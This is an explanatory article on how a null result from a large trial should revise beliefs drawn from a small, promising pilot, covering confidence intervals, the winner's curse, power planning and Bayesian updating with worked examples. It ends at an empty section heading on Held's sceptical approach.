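# How much a null result from a larger study should change beliefs based on a promising, underpowered pilot

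## What a pilot, a larger study and a null result each tell you

A pilot is a small study that researchers run before a larger one, either to check that the larger study can work or to look for early signs that a treatment does something. Pilots are common in medicine, psychology and much of social science because full-sized studies are slow and expensive, and funders usually want some preliminary evidence before paying for one. Sometimes a pilot looks very promising, but the larger study finds an effect close to zero. Anyone who had come to believe in the treatment then has to decide what to believe given both results.

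The standard statistical method for working this out is Bayes' rule, which combines what a person believed beforehand with what the new data show and gives more weight to whichever is more informative. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what goes into the rule, such as how far to trust a striking result from a few dozen people and how large an effect has to be to matter.

### Two studies of one treatment

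In an invented pilot, 20 people receive a treatment and 20 do not, and a symptom score measures whether it helps. The treated group does better, with an effect size of 0.70. The effect size here is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, an effect size of 0.70 is an improvement of 7 points.

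A different 40 people would have produced a different figure. The standard error is how far chance alone typically puts a study's estimate from the true effect, and in this pilot it is 0.32. Researchers usually turn it into a 95% confidence interval, which runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.07 to 1.33. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes the interval as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than the sizes outside it, provided the study's assumptions hold. Across many sound studies, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect.

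The P value is the probability that a study would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the treatment did nothing and all the other assumptions were correct. The pilot's P value is about 0.03, which is statistically significant by the conventional threshold of 0.05 or less. Power is the probability that a study reaches statistical significance if the effect has a stated size. The pilot's power was very low. If the true effect were 0.5, only about a third of studies this small would reach significance.

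The larger study has 500 people in each group. Its estimate is 0.05.

| | Pilot | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 20 | 500 |
| Estimated effect size | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Standard error | 0.32 | 0.063 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.07 to 1.33 | −0.07 to 0.17 |
| P value | about 0.03 | about 0.43 |
| Power if the true effect is 0.2 | about 10% | about 89% |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so a study with 25 times as many has a standard error one-fifth as large. How much should someone who was impressed by the pilot's 0.70 now change their mind?

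### What a pilot is for

The main guidance on pilot trials is an extension of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for reports of randomised trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. The extension, *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), defines a pilot trial as a smaller version of all or part of a future definitive trial. It says the primary aim of a pilot is to assess whether the larger trial can and should go ahead, and how, rather than to test whether the treatment works.

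One of their examples is a pilot of a programme to train family doctors in prescribing antibiotics. The investigators had decided in advance that at least half of the practices they contacted should take part. Only 24% did, and they concluded that the plan for the larger trial needed changes. A small study can be very useful for checking whether a trial plan is workable. It can also give a rough idea of how much the outcome varies from person to person, which researchers need to know to choose the size of the main trial.

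A pilot usually has too little power to test whether a treatment works, so Eldridge and colleagues advise against formal hypothesis tests of effectiveness in pilots. If researchers report estimated effects, they should give confidence intervals without P values, and nobody should rely on those estimates for clinical decisions. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which updates the main checklist, leaves the pilot guidance in force for now.

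Drug developers do run early "proof of concept" trials to look for signs of benefit, since somebody has to decide whether to fund the next stage. Lee, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, accept that purpose for pilots too, and would relax the usual 5% significance threshold. They argue that a false alarm does less harm in a pilot. In a definitive trial, it means that doctors adopt a useless treatment, whereas in a pilot it mostly means that a sponsor pays for a larger trial that finds nothing. This seems a reasonable way to choose what to study next, but passing a deliberately relaxed threshold is a poor guide to whether a treatment works.

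In practice, researchers often test for effectiveness in pilots. Arain, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *What is a pilot or feasibility study?*, looked at pilots of interventions in seven medical journals in 2007 and 2008, and found hypothesis tests in 21 of 26. The practice appears to have continued after the CONSORT guidance came out. Khan, Brar and colleagues (2022), in *The reporting of pilot and feasibility studies*, reviewed 111 dental pilots from 2017 to 2020, with a median of 25 participants. Some 53% reported hypothesis tests without cautioning readers about how far the results would generalise, another 24% reported tests with a caution, and none set criteria for going on to a larger trial. Horne, Lancaster and colleagues (2018), in *Pilot trials in physical activity journals*, found no clear feasibility objective in 55% of the 31 pilots they examined. Reporting is also still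 incomplete. Chung, Grant and colleagues (2026), in *The reporting of CONSORT items and key feasibility elements*, studied 147 pilots in hip and knee replacement, with 31 participants on average, and found that the typical report covered about 55% of the checklist items that applied to it.

So readers tend to see a P value of 0.03 from 40 people reported in the same way as one from a thousand, and often no later study corrects the impression this gives. Arain and colleagues examined 90 pilots from 2000 and 2001 and found that only 8 had led to a major study, so the person in the running example is unusual in having a second result.

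### Two meanings of a null result

A null result is an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero, meaning that its confidence interval includes zero and its P value is above 0.05. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that this can happen either because the treatment makes no meaningful difference or because the study was too small, or its data too variable, to detect one reliably.

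Suppose the pilot had estimated an effect of 0.05, the same as the larger study. Its interval would have run from about −0.58 to 0.68, which includes substantial harm, no effect, and a benefit almost as large as the one the pilot actually found. Such a result should not change anyone's mind much. The larger study's result is far more informative because the upper limit of its interval is only 0.17, although both results would be labeled "not significant".

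*Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026) calls a null result "bounded" if its interval excludes effects large enough to matter, and "vacuous" if the interval includes both zero and effects that matter. In the paper's example, effects on an economic outcome start to matter at about 0.1. An interval from −0.02 to 0.04 is then a bounded null, which is informative because it rules out effects that large.

Reading an interval this way requires knowing the smallest effect worth having, which the data cannot determine. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends that researchers choose and justify that number before they see the data, on practical, clinical or economic grounds. In the running example, if an effect has to reach 0.2 to be worth having, the larger study rules out a useful benefit. If 0.1 would be enough, as it might be for a cheap and harmless pill,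 the study has not settled the matter, because the interval includes 0.1.

Lee and colleagues discuss a trial that compared community leg ulcer clinics with home care by district nurses. One outcome was a general health score from 0 to 100, on which they took 5 points as the smallest worthwhile difference. They treated the first 40 patients as if they were a pilot. After three months, the clinic patients with complete data scored 12.8 points higher, with an interval from −0.8 to 26.6. In the full trial, the difference after twelve months was 3.3 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 10.8. The original 1998 report described no difference between the groups. Yet that interval includes gains of 5 and even 10 points, so the full trial, like the pilot, left open whether the clinics gave a worthwhile benefit. Lee and colleagues also note that the clinics may have brought a short-term benefit that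 did not last the year.

In 1995, the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned against treating "not significant" as "no effect" in a paper titled "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". That title has since become "a mantra", according to *Replication of "null results"* (2023), but the mistake is still very common. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals. It estimates that 54% to 62% of articles explicitly took a nonsignificant finding to mean that there was no effect, while only 4% to 8% discussed the possibility that a real effect had gone undetected.

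*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret statistics. In research with Australian university students, 39% read a nonsignificant result as "no effect" when it was presented as a significance test, against 13% when it was presented as a confidence interval. Someone who hears that a larger trial "found no effect" would therefore do well to check the confidence interval before changing their beliefs.

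### Beliefs before and after

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect over many studies. It is not the probability that the true effect lies inside a particular interval, even a narrow one. Greenland and colleagues explain that a range with a 95% probability of containing the true effect requires further assumptions about how large the effect is likely to be. Those assumptions make up the prior, which is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible effects before taking in a study's data. The posterior is the updated set of probabilities after taking in the data.

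Lee and colleagues try three priors on the leg ulcer clinics. One is "non-informative", which means that it adds almost nothing to the data. The second is a pessimist's, who expects a gain of about 4 points and is 90% sure that the truth lies between −1 and 9. The third is an optimist's, who expects about 7 and is 90% sure that it lies between 4 and 10. Lee and colleagues advise caution because a pilot contains so little data that the prior can strongly influence the posterior, so the pessimist and the optimist could draw different conclusions from the same forty patients.

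In the running example, a person updates their beliefs twice. They start with a prior, perhaps that most new treatments of this kind do little, and the pilot shifts it. The posterior after the pilot is then their prior for the larger study. Someone "impressed by the pilot" holds a belief of about 0.70 just before the larger study. Bayes' rule gives how far the larger study should move them, which depends partly on how close their belief is to 0.70 and how firmly they hold it.

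It is better to compare the two studies' estimates and intervals than to call the evidence mixed because one study was significant and the other was not. Greenland and colleagues show why with two imaginary trials that both find a difference of exactly 3. The standard error is 2 in the first trial and 1 in the second, which gives P values of 0.13 and 0.003, so only the second is significant even though the estimates are identical. In the running example, the intervals overlap only between 0.07 and 0.17, so if one true effect is to fit both studies well, it has to be small.

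How much a null result should change a belief also depends on the belief. The larger study's estimate lies ten standard errors below 0.70, which is strong evidence against an effect of about that size if both studies measured the same effect, which is not always so. The larger study is also good evidence against a useful effect if "useful" means 0.2, but it leaves the question open if "useful" means 0.1. The belief that the treatment has some effect, however slight, is much harder to rule out. The larger study's data fit a true effect of 0.05 slightly better than they fit zero, and if the true effect were 0.05, even a study of a thousand people would have had only about one chance in eight of reaching significance. Someone might reasonably decide the treatment isn't worth using and still suspect that it has a small effect.

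All of this takes the pilot's 0.70 at face value, but small studies that attract attention for their results tend to overstate the effect.

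## Why a promising small study usually overstates the effect

Suppose the invented treatment has a true effect of 0.2 and 1,000 teams each run the same pilot with 20 people per group. Their estimates vary widely, and about a quarter fall below zero, but they average about 0.2. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased if its average over many repeated studies equals the true effect.

Now suppose that only the statistically significant pilots get any attention. The standard error is 0.32, so an estimate has to be at least 0.62 away from zero to be significant. (A t-test, the usual test for samples this small, raises the threshold slightly, to 0.64.) About 97 of the 1,000 pilots reach significance, which corresponds to a power of about 10%. The treatment appears to help in 92 of them and to do harm in the other 5. The average size of the 97 estimates, ignoring direction, is 0.76, or 3.8 times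 the true effect.

A small study can overstate an effect even when the researchers do nothing wrong. If the true effect is 0.2, a pilot of 40 people that estimated it accurately could not reach significance, so any such pilot that does reach significance overstates the size of the effect. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) call the habit of attending only to significant results the "significance filter". The resulting overstatement is the winner's curse. Their paper, *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1926 that he preferred to set the standard at 5% and "ignore entirely all results which fail to reach this level".

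### How large the overstatement is

The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect, so here it is 3.8. For a given significance threshold, it depends only on the true effect divided by the standard error. Call that number s, which is 0.63 in the example. If the estimates follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

power = Φ(s − 1.96) + [1 − Φ(s + 1.96)]

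where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first term, 0.092 here, is the chance of a significant result in the right direction. The second, 0.005, is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. Dividing the second by the total gives the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign, which is about 5%. Van Zwet and Cator's formula for the average significant estimate then gives

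exaggeration ratio = 1 + [φ(1.96 − s) + φ(1.96 + s) − 2s(1 − Φ(1.96 + s))] / (s × power)

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. In the example, the part in square brackets comes to 0.173 and s × power to 0.061, which makes the ratio 3.8.

Earlier researchers had seen in simulations that the ratio is worst when power is low. Van Zwet and Cator proved it. The ratio is always above 1, and it falls steadily as s rises, and so as power rises. These are the figures for a pilot with 20 people per group:

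| True effect | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.74 | 15 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.75 | 7.5 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.83 | 1.7 | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 0.95 | 1.2 | under 0.1% |

The average significant estimate hardly changes as the true effect goes from 0.05 to 0.5. A significant pilot of this size tends to produce an estimate of around 0.7 or 0.8, so the 0.70 in the running example is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Reaching significance is itself some evidence of a larger effect, because it happens about seven times as often when the true effect is 0.5 as when it is 0.05.

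A study with 500 people per group overstates the effect far less. If the true effect is 0.2, significant estimates from studies this size average about 0.21.

Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, points out that the inflation requires both a significance threshold and low power. He simulated studies in which the true odds ratio was 1.10. An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, and 1 means no difference. With 1,000 people per group, the significant studies had a median odds ratio of 1.23. With 250 per group, the median was 1.51, so a 10% increase in the odds looked like a 51% increase.

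A stricter significance threshold makes the overstatement worse, because an estimate then needs a larger chance error to pass. If the running example's pilot had to reach a P value of 0.005, its significant estimates would average about 1.0, five times the truth. The looser thresholds that Lee and colleagues favour for pilots reduce the overstatement. At a threshold of 20%, the average would be about 0.59, although 10% of the significant results would have the wrong sign.

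Selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. Van Zwet and Cator prove that if the true effect is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero (a power of about half or less), the 95% intervals around significant results contain the truth less than 95% of the time. In the example, about 67 of the 97 significant pilots (69%) have an interval that contains the true effect of 0.2. The running example's interval, 0.07 to 1.33, also contains it.

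### Checking a particular study

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Francis Tuerlinckx introduced the terms "Type S error" (for sign) and "Type M error" (for magnitude) in 2000. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) shows how to check an individual study for these errors. The researcher takes a plausible true effect from outside evidence and the standard error from the study, then calculates what results many repetitions of the study would produce.

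One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a 2007 paper by Kanazawa, which used survey data on 2,972 people and reported that the most attractive parents had more daughters. Girls made up 56% of their first-born children, against 48% for everyone else, with a P value of 0.015. Other research on the sex ratio at birth has mostly found differences of around one percentage point, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference here to be well under that. The standard error was 3.3 points, so even this sample was small for an effect of that size. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this design would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.3 points, the overstatement would be about 25-fold, and the sign would be wrong about 40% of the time.

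A treatment that succeeds in a study of only 40 people doesn't necessarily work very well, though people sometimes reason that it must. Small studies can reach significance through luck as well as through large effects, and when large effects are rare, luck accounts for many of the successes. Gelman and Carlin call it a common misconception that reaching significance with low power is especially impressive.

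Simpson (2022), in *A Recipe for Disappointment*, objects that the check partly assumes its conclusion, because anyone who starts from a true effect much smaller than the estimate has already assumed that the estimate is too large. This is true. If the invented treatment's true effect were 0.70, the pilot would have had about 60% power, and its significant results would overstate the effect by only about 30%. The check therefore depends on the assumed effect, but Gelman and Carlin insist that this effect should come from outside the study. Here, the reason to doubt the 0.70 is outside evidence that treatments like this one rarely have effects that large.

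Researchers also disagree about whether the two error measures are useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues, argues that researchers should instead report the "critical effect size", the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, or an estimate adjusted for selection. In a comment that Lakens (2025) added to his blog post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Gelman replied that he still recommends the measures to others but rarely uses them in his own applied work, because he rarely selects results by significance. Both sides agree that selection inflates estimates. The critical effect size is easier to use than the error measures because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect. It is 0.62 for the running example's pilot, so any significant result would have looked large.

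### Oil leases and regression to the mean

The winner's curse gets its name from auctions. Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, and AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* says the phrase first appeared in their 1971 paper on competitive bidding. Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill on the same land. Nobody knows how much oil is there, so each makes an estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to win, and it has probably overestimated. *On Competitive Bidding* put the argument into a formal model and found that it held much more generally than the engineers had proposed. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

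The same overestimation happens without a significance test, both in auctions and whenever people pick the best-looking of several uncertain options. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler later called this the "optimizer's curse". Suppose a funder looks at pilots of ten different treatments, each with a true effect of 0.2 and 20 people per group, and backs the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will average about 0.69, close to the 0.70 in the running example.

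The general phenomenon is regression to the mean. Unusually high measurements tend to be partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement. Simpson shows this with a simulated set of trials that has no publication bias. The true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each trial's standard error is 0.25. Trials with a true effect of 0.6 have estimates that average 0.6, but trials with an estimate of 0.6 have true effects that average only 0.48. Effects a little below 0.6 are more common than effects a little above it, so more of these trials were lucky than unlucky. Low estimates, conversely, tend to understate the effect.

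A high estimate can be unbiased and still probably be too high. Unbiased means that the estimates from all the trials one might run of a treatment would average out to its true effect. But the likely true effect given one high estimate also depends on how common large effects are.

### Where the selection happens

A pilot can pass through several filters before anyone hears of it. The first is the choice of which outcome to report. A pilot of a treatment for back pain might measure pain, sleep, mood, mobility and days off work. If the true effect on each is 0.2 and the five results are independent, the chance that at least one will be significant is about 40%, compared with 10% for a single outcome. If the treatment does nothing, the chance is still about 23%. Outcomes are usually correlated, which lowers these figures, but a report that focuses on the best of the five will still overstate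 the effect.

Researchers also choose how to analyse the data. Ioannidis simulated a dataset of 250 people and analysed it in several defensible ways, for example by excluding a few participants or reclassifying five doubtful observations. The odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.88. He also cites studies that compared clinical trial protocols with the published reports and found that researchers had often reported outcomes selectively.

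The next filter is publication. Van Zwet and Cator converted more than a million confidence intervals from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019 into z-values (the estimate divided by its standard error). Values between −2 and 2, which are not significant, were strikingly scarce. They also collected 732 z-values from preliminary analyses that researchers had run before choosing which variables to keep, so selection had not yet happened. Small values were the most common there, which supports the view that the gap in the larger collection comes from selective reporting. Researchers have separately studied how much selection inflates published trial results by comparing large numbers of trials.

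Funders and investigators also prefer to follow up promising pilots, so the pilots that lead to a larger study tend to be those with good results, even if researchers publish every pilot in full. The larger study in the running example was probably run because the pilot's result was good. If so, the pilot's estimate is likely to be too high, even if its team reported everything honestly.

Pilots can also overstate effects for reasons other than selection, for example if the people who designed a treatment deliver it more carefully than staff in a larger trial can.

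### Using the pilot to plan the larger study

Researchers often use a pilot's estimate to decide how many people the larger study needs. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. For 80% power, a study needs about 33 people per group to detect an effect of 0.70 and about 393 to detect an effect of 0.2. If the true effect is 0.2, a team that relied on a pilot estimate of 0.70 would run a study one-twelfth of the necessary size, with about 13% power.

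The problem arises even without selection, because pilots are so noisy. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, describe a pilot with 100 people in each group, in which 94% of treated patients and 90% of controls survive. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. If the true difference is 1 point, a study designed around the pilot's estimate would need to be 16 times larger to have the intended power. If that study reached significance without being enlarged, its estimate would also be inflated.

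*When power analyses based on pilot data are biased* (Albers and Lakens, 2018) describes a further problem called follow-up bias. Researchers can only afford studies up to a certain size, and the smaller a pilot's estimate, the larger the next study has to be. They drop the idea when the estimate is small and go ahead when it is large, so the pilots that lead to larger studies are the ones with the highest estimates. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens) gives an example in which the true effect is of medium size, but a pilot might easily produce an estimate so low that the next study would need 957 participants, and many teams would stop there.

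In the running example, suppose researchers can enroll at most 100 people per group and want 80% power in the follow-up study. They will go ahead only if the pilot's estimate is about 0.40 or more. If the true effect is 0.2, about 27% of pilots will meet that condition, and their estimates will average 0.59, nearly three times the true effect. Even the largest follow-up studies, with 100 people per group, will have only about 29% power to detect the true effect.

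Albers and Lakens simulated running a small pilot, using its estimated effect to set the size of the main study, and going ahead only if that size was feasible. The main studies had less power than planned even when there was no publication bias. Part of the shortfall came from the measure of effect size, and they advise against planning a study with eta squared, the share of the variation in people's scores that group membership accounts for, because small samples tend to overestimate it.

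In *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, Simonsohn (2013) warns against the common practice of taking a published effect at face value when choosing a replication's sample size, because journals mostly publish significant results.

Some methods try to correct for this overstatement. Lakens describes a published result whose estimate, taken at face value, calls for 17 people in each of three groups. A method that assumes journals publish only significant results raises the number to 73. Another approach is to plan for the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the estimate. In the running example, that is an effect of about 0.43, which calls for about 84 people per group instead of 33. Even then, the power to detect a true effect of 0.2 would be only about 25%. Lakens concludes that no method can produce an accurate power calculation from a small or possibly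 biased study, and he generally prefers to plan for the smallest effect worth having.

A team that trusted the pilot's estimate of 0.70 and recruited 33 people per group would also learn little from a null result. If it estimated an effect of 0.05, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.43 to 0.53.

### Why the effect may still be real

The winner's curse is a reason to expect the true effect to be smaller than the estimate, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero, and a smaller effect could still be well worth having. Ioannidis's argument is explicitly about associations that really exist, and the calculations with 0.2 assume a real effect throughout.

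Pilot estimates are noisy, but they need not be biased. In *Treatment Effect Estimates From Pilot Trials Are Unreliable*, Troy, Neely and colleagues (2023) simulated pilots with 20 people per group for a treatment that cut the risk of an event by a quarter. They kept every result, not just the promising ones, and the estimates were distributed around the true effect. About 20% of the pilots wrongly suggested that the treatment might be harmful. When they simulated a treatment that did nothing, half of the pilots suggested a benefit. A real pilot is close to this unselected case if its team named one outcome in advance and the larger study would have gone ahead whatever the pilot found.

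A careful reader would usually discount a striking estimate because of regression to the mean. The reader needs some idea of how large such effects typically are to decide how much to discount it. Statisticians disagree about whether someone who already makes this discount with Bayes' rule should also correct for selection.

Someone who had already discounted the pilot's 0.70 to perhaps 0.2 would have expected most of the fall to the larger study's 0.05.

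## How Bayes' rule weighs the larger null result against the pilot

Bayes' rule lowers 0.70 to about 0.2 for someone who doubted from the start that the treatment had a large effect. The arithmetic is simple if both studies measure the same true effect and each study's estimate follows a normal distribution around it.

### The updating formula

The precision of an estimate is one divided by its squared standard error. The pilot's precision is 10 and the larger study's is 250, because it has 25 times as many participants. A prior also has a precision, which is one divided by its squared standard deviation. If the prior and the estimate are both normal, the posterior is normal too, and

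posterior precision = prior precision + study precision

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + study precision × estimate) / posterior precision

The posterior mean is therefore an average of what the person believed and what the study found, weighted by precision.

A sceptic might have a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives it a precision of 25. This person thinks the treatment is as likely to harm as to help, and puts the chance of an effect above 0.2 at about 16%. After the pilot, the posterior mean is (25 × 0 + 10 × 0.70) / 35 = 0.20. That posterior is the prior for the larger study, which lowers the mean to (35 × 0.20 + 250 × 0.05) / 285 = 0.07.

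| | Precision | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of an effect above 0 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either study | 25 | 0 | 0.20 | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| After the pilot | 35 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 88% | 72% | 50% |
| After the larger study | 285 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 88% | 30% | 1% |

The sceptic's confidence that the treatment does some good hardly changes, but their belief in an effect above 0.2 falls sharply. The chance that the effect is positive depends on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero. The larger study cut both the mean and the standard deviation to about a third of their previous values, so the mean is still 1.2 standard deviations above zero. The mean used to be 0.2, but 0.2 is now more than two standard deviations above it.

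The chance of a positive effect stayed at 88% partly because of the particular numbers used. If the larger study had estimated 0 instead of 0.05, that chance would have dropped to 66%, and an estimate of −0.05 would have lowered it to 37%. In all three cases, the chance of an effect above 0.2 is about 1% or less.

### How much the starting belief matters

Someone more open to large effects might have a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5. Taking the pilot at face value amounts to having a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible beforehand.

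| Prior | Mean after the pilot | Chance of an effect above 0.2 | Mean after the larger study | Chance of an effect above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.068 | 1% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.50 | 87% | 0.074 | 2% |
| Flat | 0.70 | 94% | 0.075 | 2% |

These three people disagree widely after the pilot and hardly at all after the larger study, so they have to revise their beliefs by very different amounts. The sceptic's best guess falls by 0.13 and the face-value reader's by more than 0.6. How much a null result should change someone's beliefs therefore depends mostly on how far the pilot had moved them.

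The larger study gets 88% of the weight in the sceptic's final average, the prior gets 9%, and the pilot gets 4%. Pawel and Held (2021) point out in *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* that a sceptical prior works like an earlier study that found exactly zero. Here that imaginary study would have had 50 people in each group, so the prior gets two and a half times as much weight as the pilot.

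A very confident prior can limit how much the larger study changes beliefs. Suppose that, before either study, someone had strong reasons to expect an effect of about 0.5 and was 95% sure it lay between 0.3 and 0.7. After both studies, their mean estimate would be 0.19, and they would still give a 45% chance to an effect above 0.2. But after the pilot, they would have expected the larger study to find an effect near 0.52, and its estimate was about four standard deviations lower. A miss this large is a good reason to doubt the prior, or to doubt that the two studies measured the same thing.

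The size of the second study matters as much as its estimate. If the study had 50 people per group instead of 500 but the same estimate of 0.05, its interval would run from −0.34 to 0.44. The sceptic's mean would fall from 0.20 to 0.14, and the chance of an effect above 0.2 would fall from 50% to 31%. After a null result from a study of that size, a believer in the treatment should still be fairly hopeful.

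Pawel, Consonni and Held (2023), in *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies*, note that a prior can incorporate outside knowledge such as related studies, expert judgement and the suspicion that the first result is exaggerated. They add that planning a replication as if the first estimate were true means, in Bayesian terms, either pretending the first study had no standard error or choosing a prior to match the data after seeing them.

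### Why the order of the studies does not matter

The order in which the sceptic reads the studies doesn't change their final belief, because precisions add. If they had read the larger study first, their mean would have gone from 0 to 0.045, with a 77% chance of a positive effect and a 0.5% chance of one above 0.2. Reading the pilot afterwards would have raised the mean to 0.07 and the chance of a positive effect to 88%, the same as when they read the pilot first.

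In *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018) show the same property with two experiments on whether great apes anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. In the first, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the place that matched the person's false belief, and in the second, 17 of 22 did. Updating on the first experiment and then on the second gives the same posterior as a single analysis of the combined 37 out of 52.

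The pilot therefore deserves no extra weight for coming first. If a study of 1,000 people had found an effect of 0.05 and a later study of 40 had found 0.70, the later result would look like a fluke, or at most a reason to think the effect is slightly larger than 0.05.

### Bayes factors

The calculations so far estimate the size of the effect. Many researchers would rather know whether there is any effect at all, and a Bayes factor addresses that by comparing two hypotheses. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the odds a person gave the hypotheses before seeing the data by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

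"No effect" makes a definite prediction. "There is an effect" doesn't, until somebody spells out how large the effect might be. If the alternative is a normal distribution of possible effects with mean m and standard deviation s, and a study has estimate x and standard error σ, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is

√(1 + s²/σ²) × exp(−½ [x²/σ² − (x − m)²/(σ² + s²)])

which is the formula in *Replication of "null results"* for a null value of zero. By convention, a Bayes factor of 3 is substantial evidence and 10 is strong. For the larger study, x is 0.05 and σ is 0.063, and the answer depends heavily on the alternative:

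| Alternative to "no effect" | How strongly the larger study favours zero |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.70 | about 6 × 10²² to 1 |
| The pilot at face value (mean 0.70, standard deviation 0.32) | 28 to 1 |
| Exactly 0.2 | 12 to 1 |
| The sceptic's belief after the pilot (mean 0.20, standard deviation 0.17) | 3 to 1 |
| Exactly 0.1 | 1 to 1 |
| Exactly 0.05 | 1 to 1.4, so slightly against zero |

Someone who took the pilot at face value expected the larger study to find about 0.70, give or take 0.32. The estimate of 0.05 was two standard deviations below that, so it is strong evidence against the face-value view. The sceptic expected about 0.20, give or take 0.18, so 0.05 is not surprising on that view. The hypothesis of no effect fits the estimate a little better only because it implies a narrower range of values around zero. The evidence favours no effect by 28 to 1 over the face-value view and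 by 3 to 1 over the sceptic's. Starting from even odds, the probability of no effect is therefore 97% in the first comparison and 75% in the second.

A report that a trial "favours the null by 28 to 1" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also describes the alternative. Vague alternatives are particularly misleading. If the alternative were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, most of its probability would fall on implausibly large effects, and the Bayes factor would favour zero by about 116 to 1. Widening the alternative further would increase that figure without limit. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. It makes a very wide prior a poor way to express open-mindedness in a Bayes factor, even though a wide prior did little harm when the aim was to estimate the effect.

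The pilot was not strong evidence by this measure. With the sceptic's original prior as the alternative, its data favour an effect over zero by only 1.7 to 1. Pawel and Held's formula shows that, for the pilot's P value of 0.03, no normal prior centred on zero could raise that ratio above about 3.2 to 1.

Using a Bayes factor also changes the earlier finding that belief in some effect hardly moves. The sceptic's bell-shaped prior gives no special weight to an effect of exactly zero. Another sceptic might think there is a 50% chance that the treatment does nothing, and spread the other 50% over the same bell curve. After the pilot, this second sceptic would see a 56% chance that the treatment helps and a 31% chance that the effect is above 0.2. After the larger study, these chances fall to 32% and 0.5%. How far belief in some benefit should fall therefore depends on whether an effect of exactly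 zero was a serious possibility. That is more plausible for a lucky charm than for a drug known to act on the body, which probably does something, however slight. Belief in a useful effect falls sharply under either prior.

### The replication Bayes factor

*Bayesian tests to quantify the result of a replication attempt* (Verhagen and Wagenmakers, 2014) proposes a Bayes factor for a study that repeats an earlier one. It compares a person who believes there is no effect with a person who believes what the first study showed, with the uncertainty that its standard error implies. The 28 to 1 in the running example is a replication Bayes factor because the second person starts from a flat prior and updates it on the pilot.

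Ly and colleagues found an easier way to calculate how much evidence the second study added. They divide the Bayes factor for the data from both studies by the Bayes factor for the first study alone. With the sceptic's original prior, the pilot favours an effect by 1.7 to 1 and the larger study then favours zero by 2.9 to 1, so the two together favour zero by about 1.7 to 1.

One of their examples is close to the running example. Damisch and colleagues had 28 people each try ten golf putts and told some of them that they had a lucky ball. Those people made 65% of their putts and the others made 48%, an effect size of 0.83 with an interval from 0.05 to 1.60. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell repeated the experiment with 124 people and found a difference of 2 percentage points, an effect size of 0.05. Under a standard default prior, the first study favoured an effect by only 1.8 to 1, and the two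 studies together favour no effect by about 3 to 1. Dividing the combined ratio for no effect by the first study's ratio for no effect gives the second study's contribution, about 5.7 to 1 against the lucky ball. The replication was about four times the size of the original, so it is weaker evidence than the invented study of 1,000 people.

The replication Bayes factor has two weaknesses as a guide to belief. In its original form, it takes the first study's estimate at face value, but estimates selected for statistical significance are usually too high. The larger study can then easily provide evidence against an exaggerated effect. As *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors* (2024) points out, the Bayes factor also does not explicitly account for the strength of the first study's evidence against zero effect.

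### Held's sceptical approach and the shrinkage paradox

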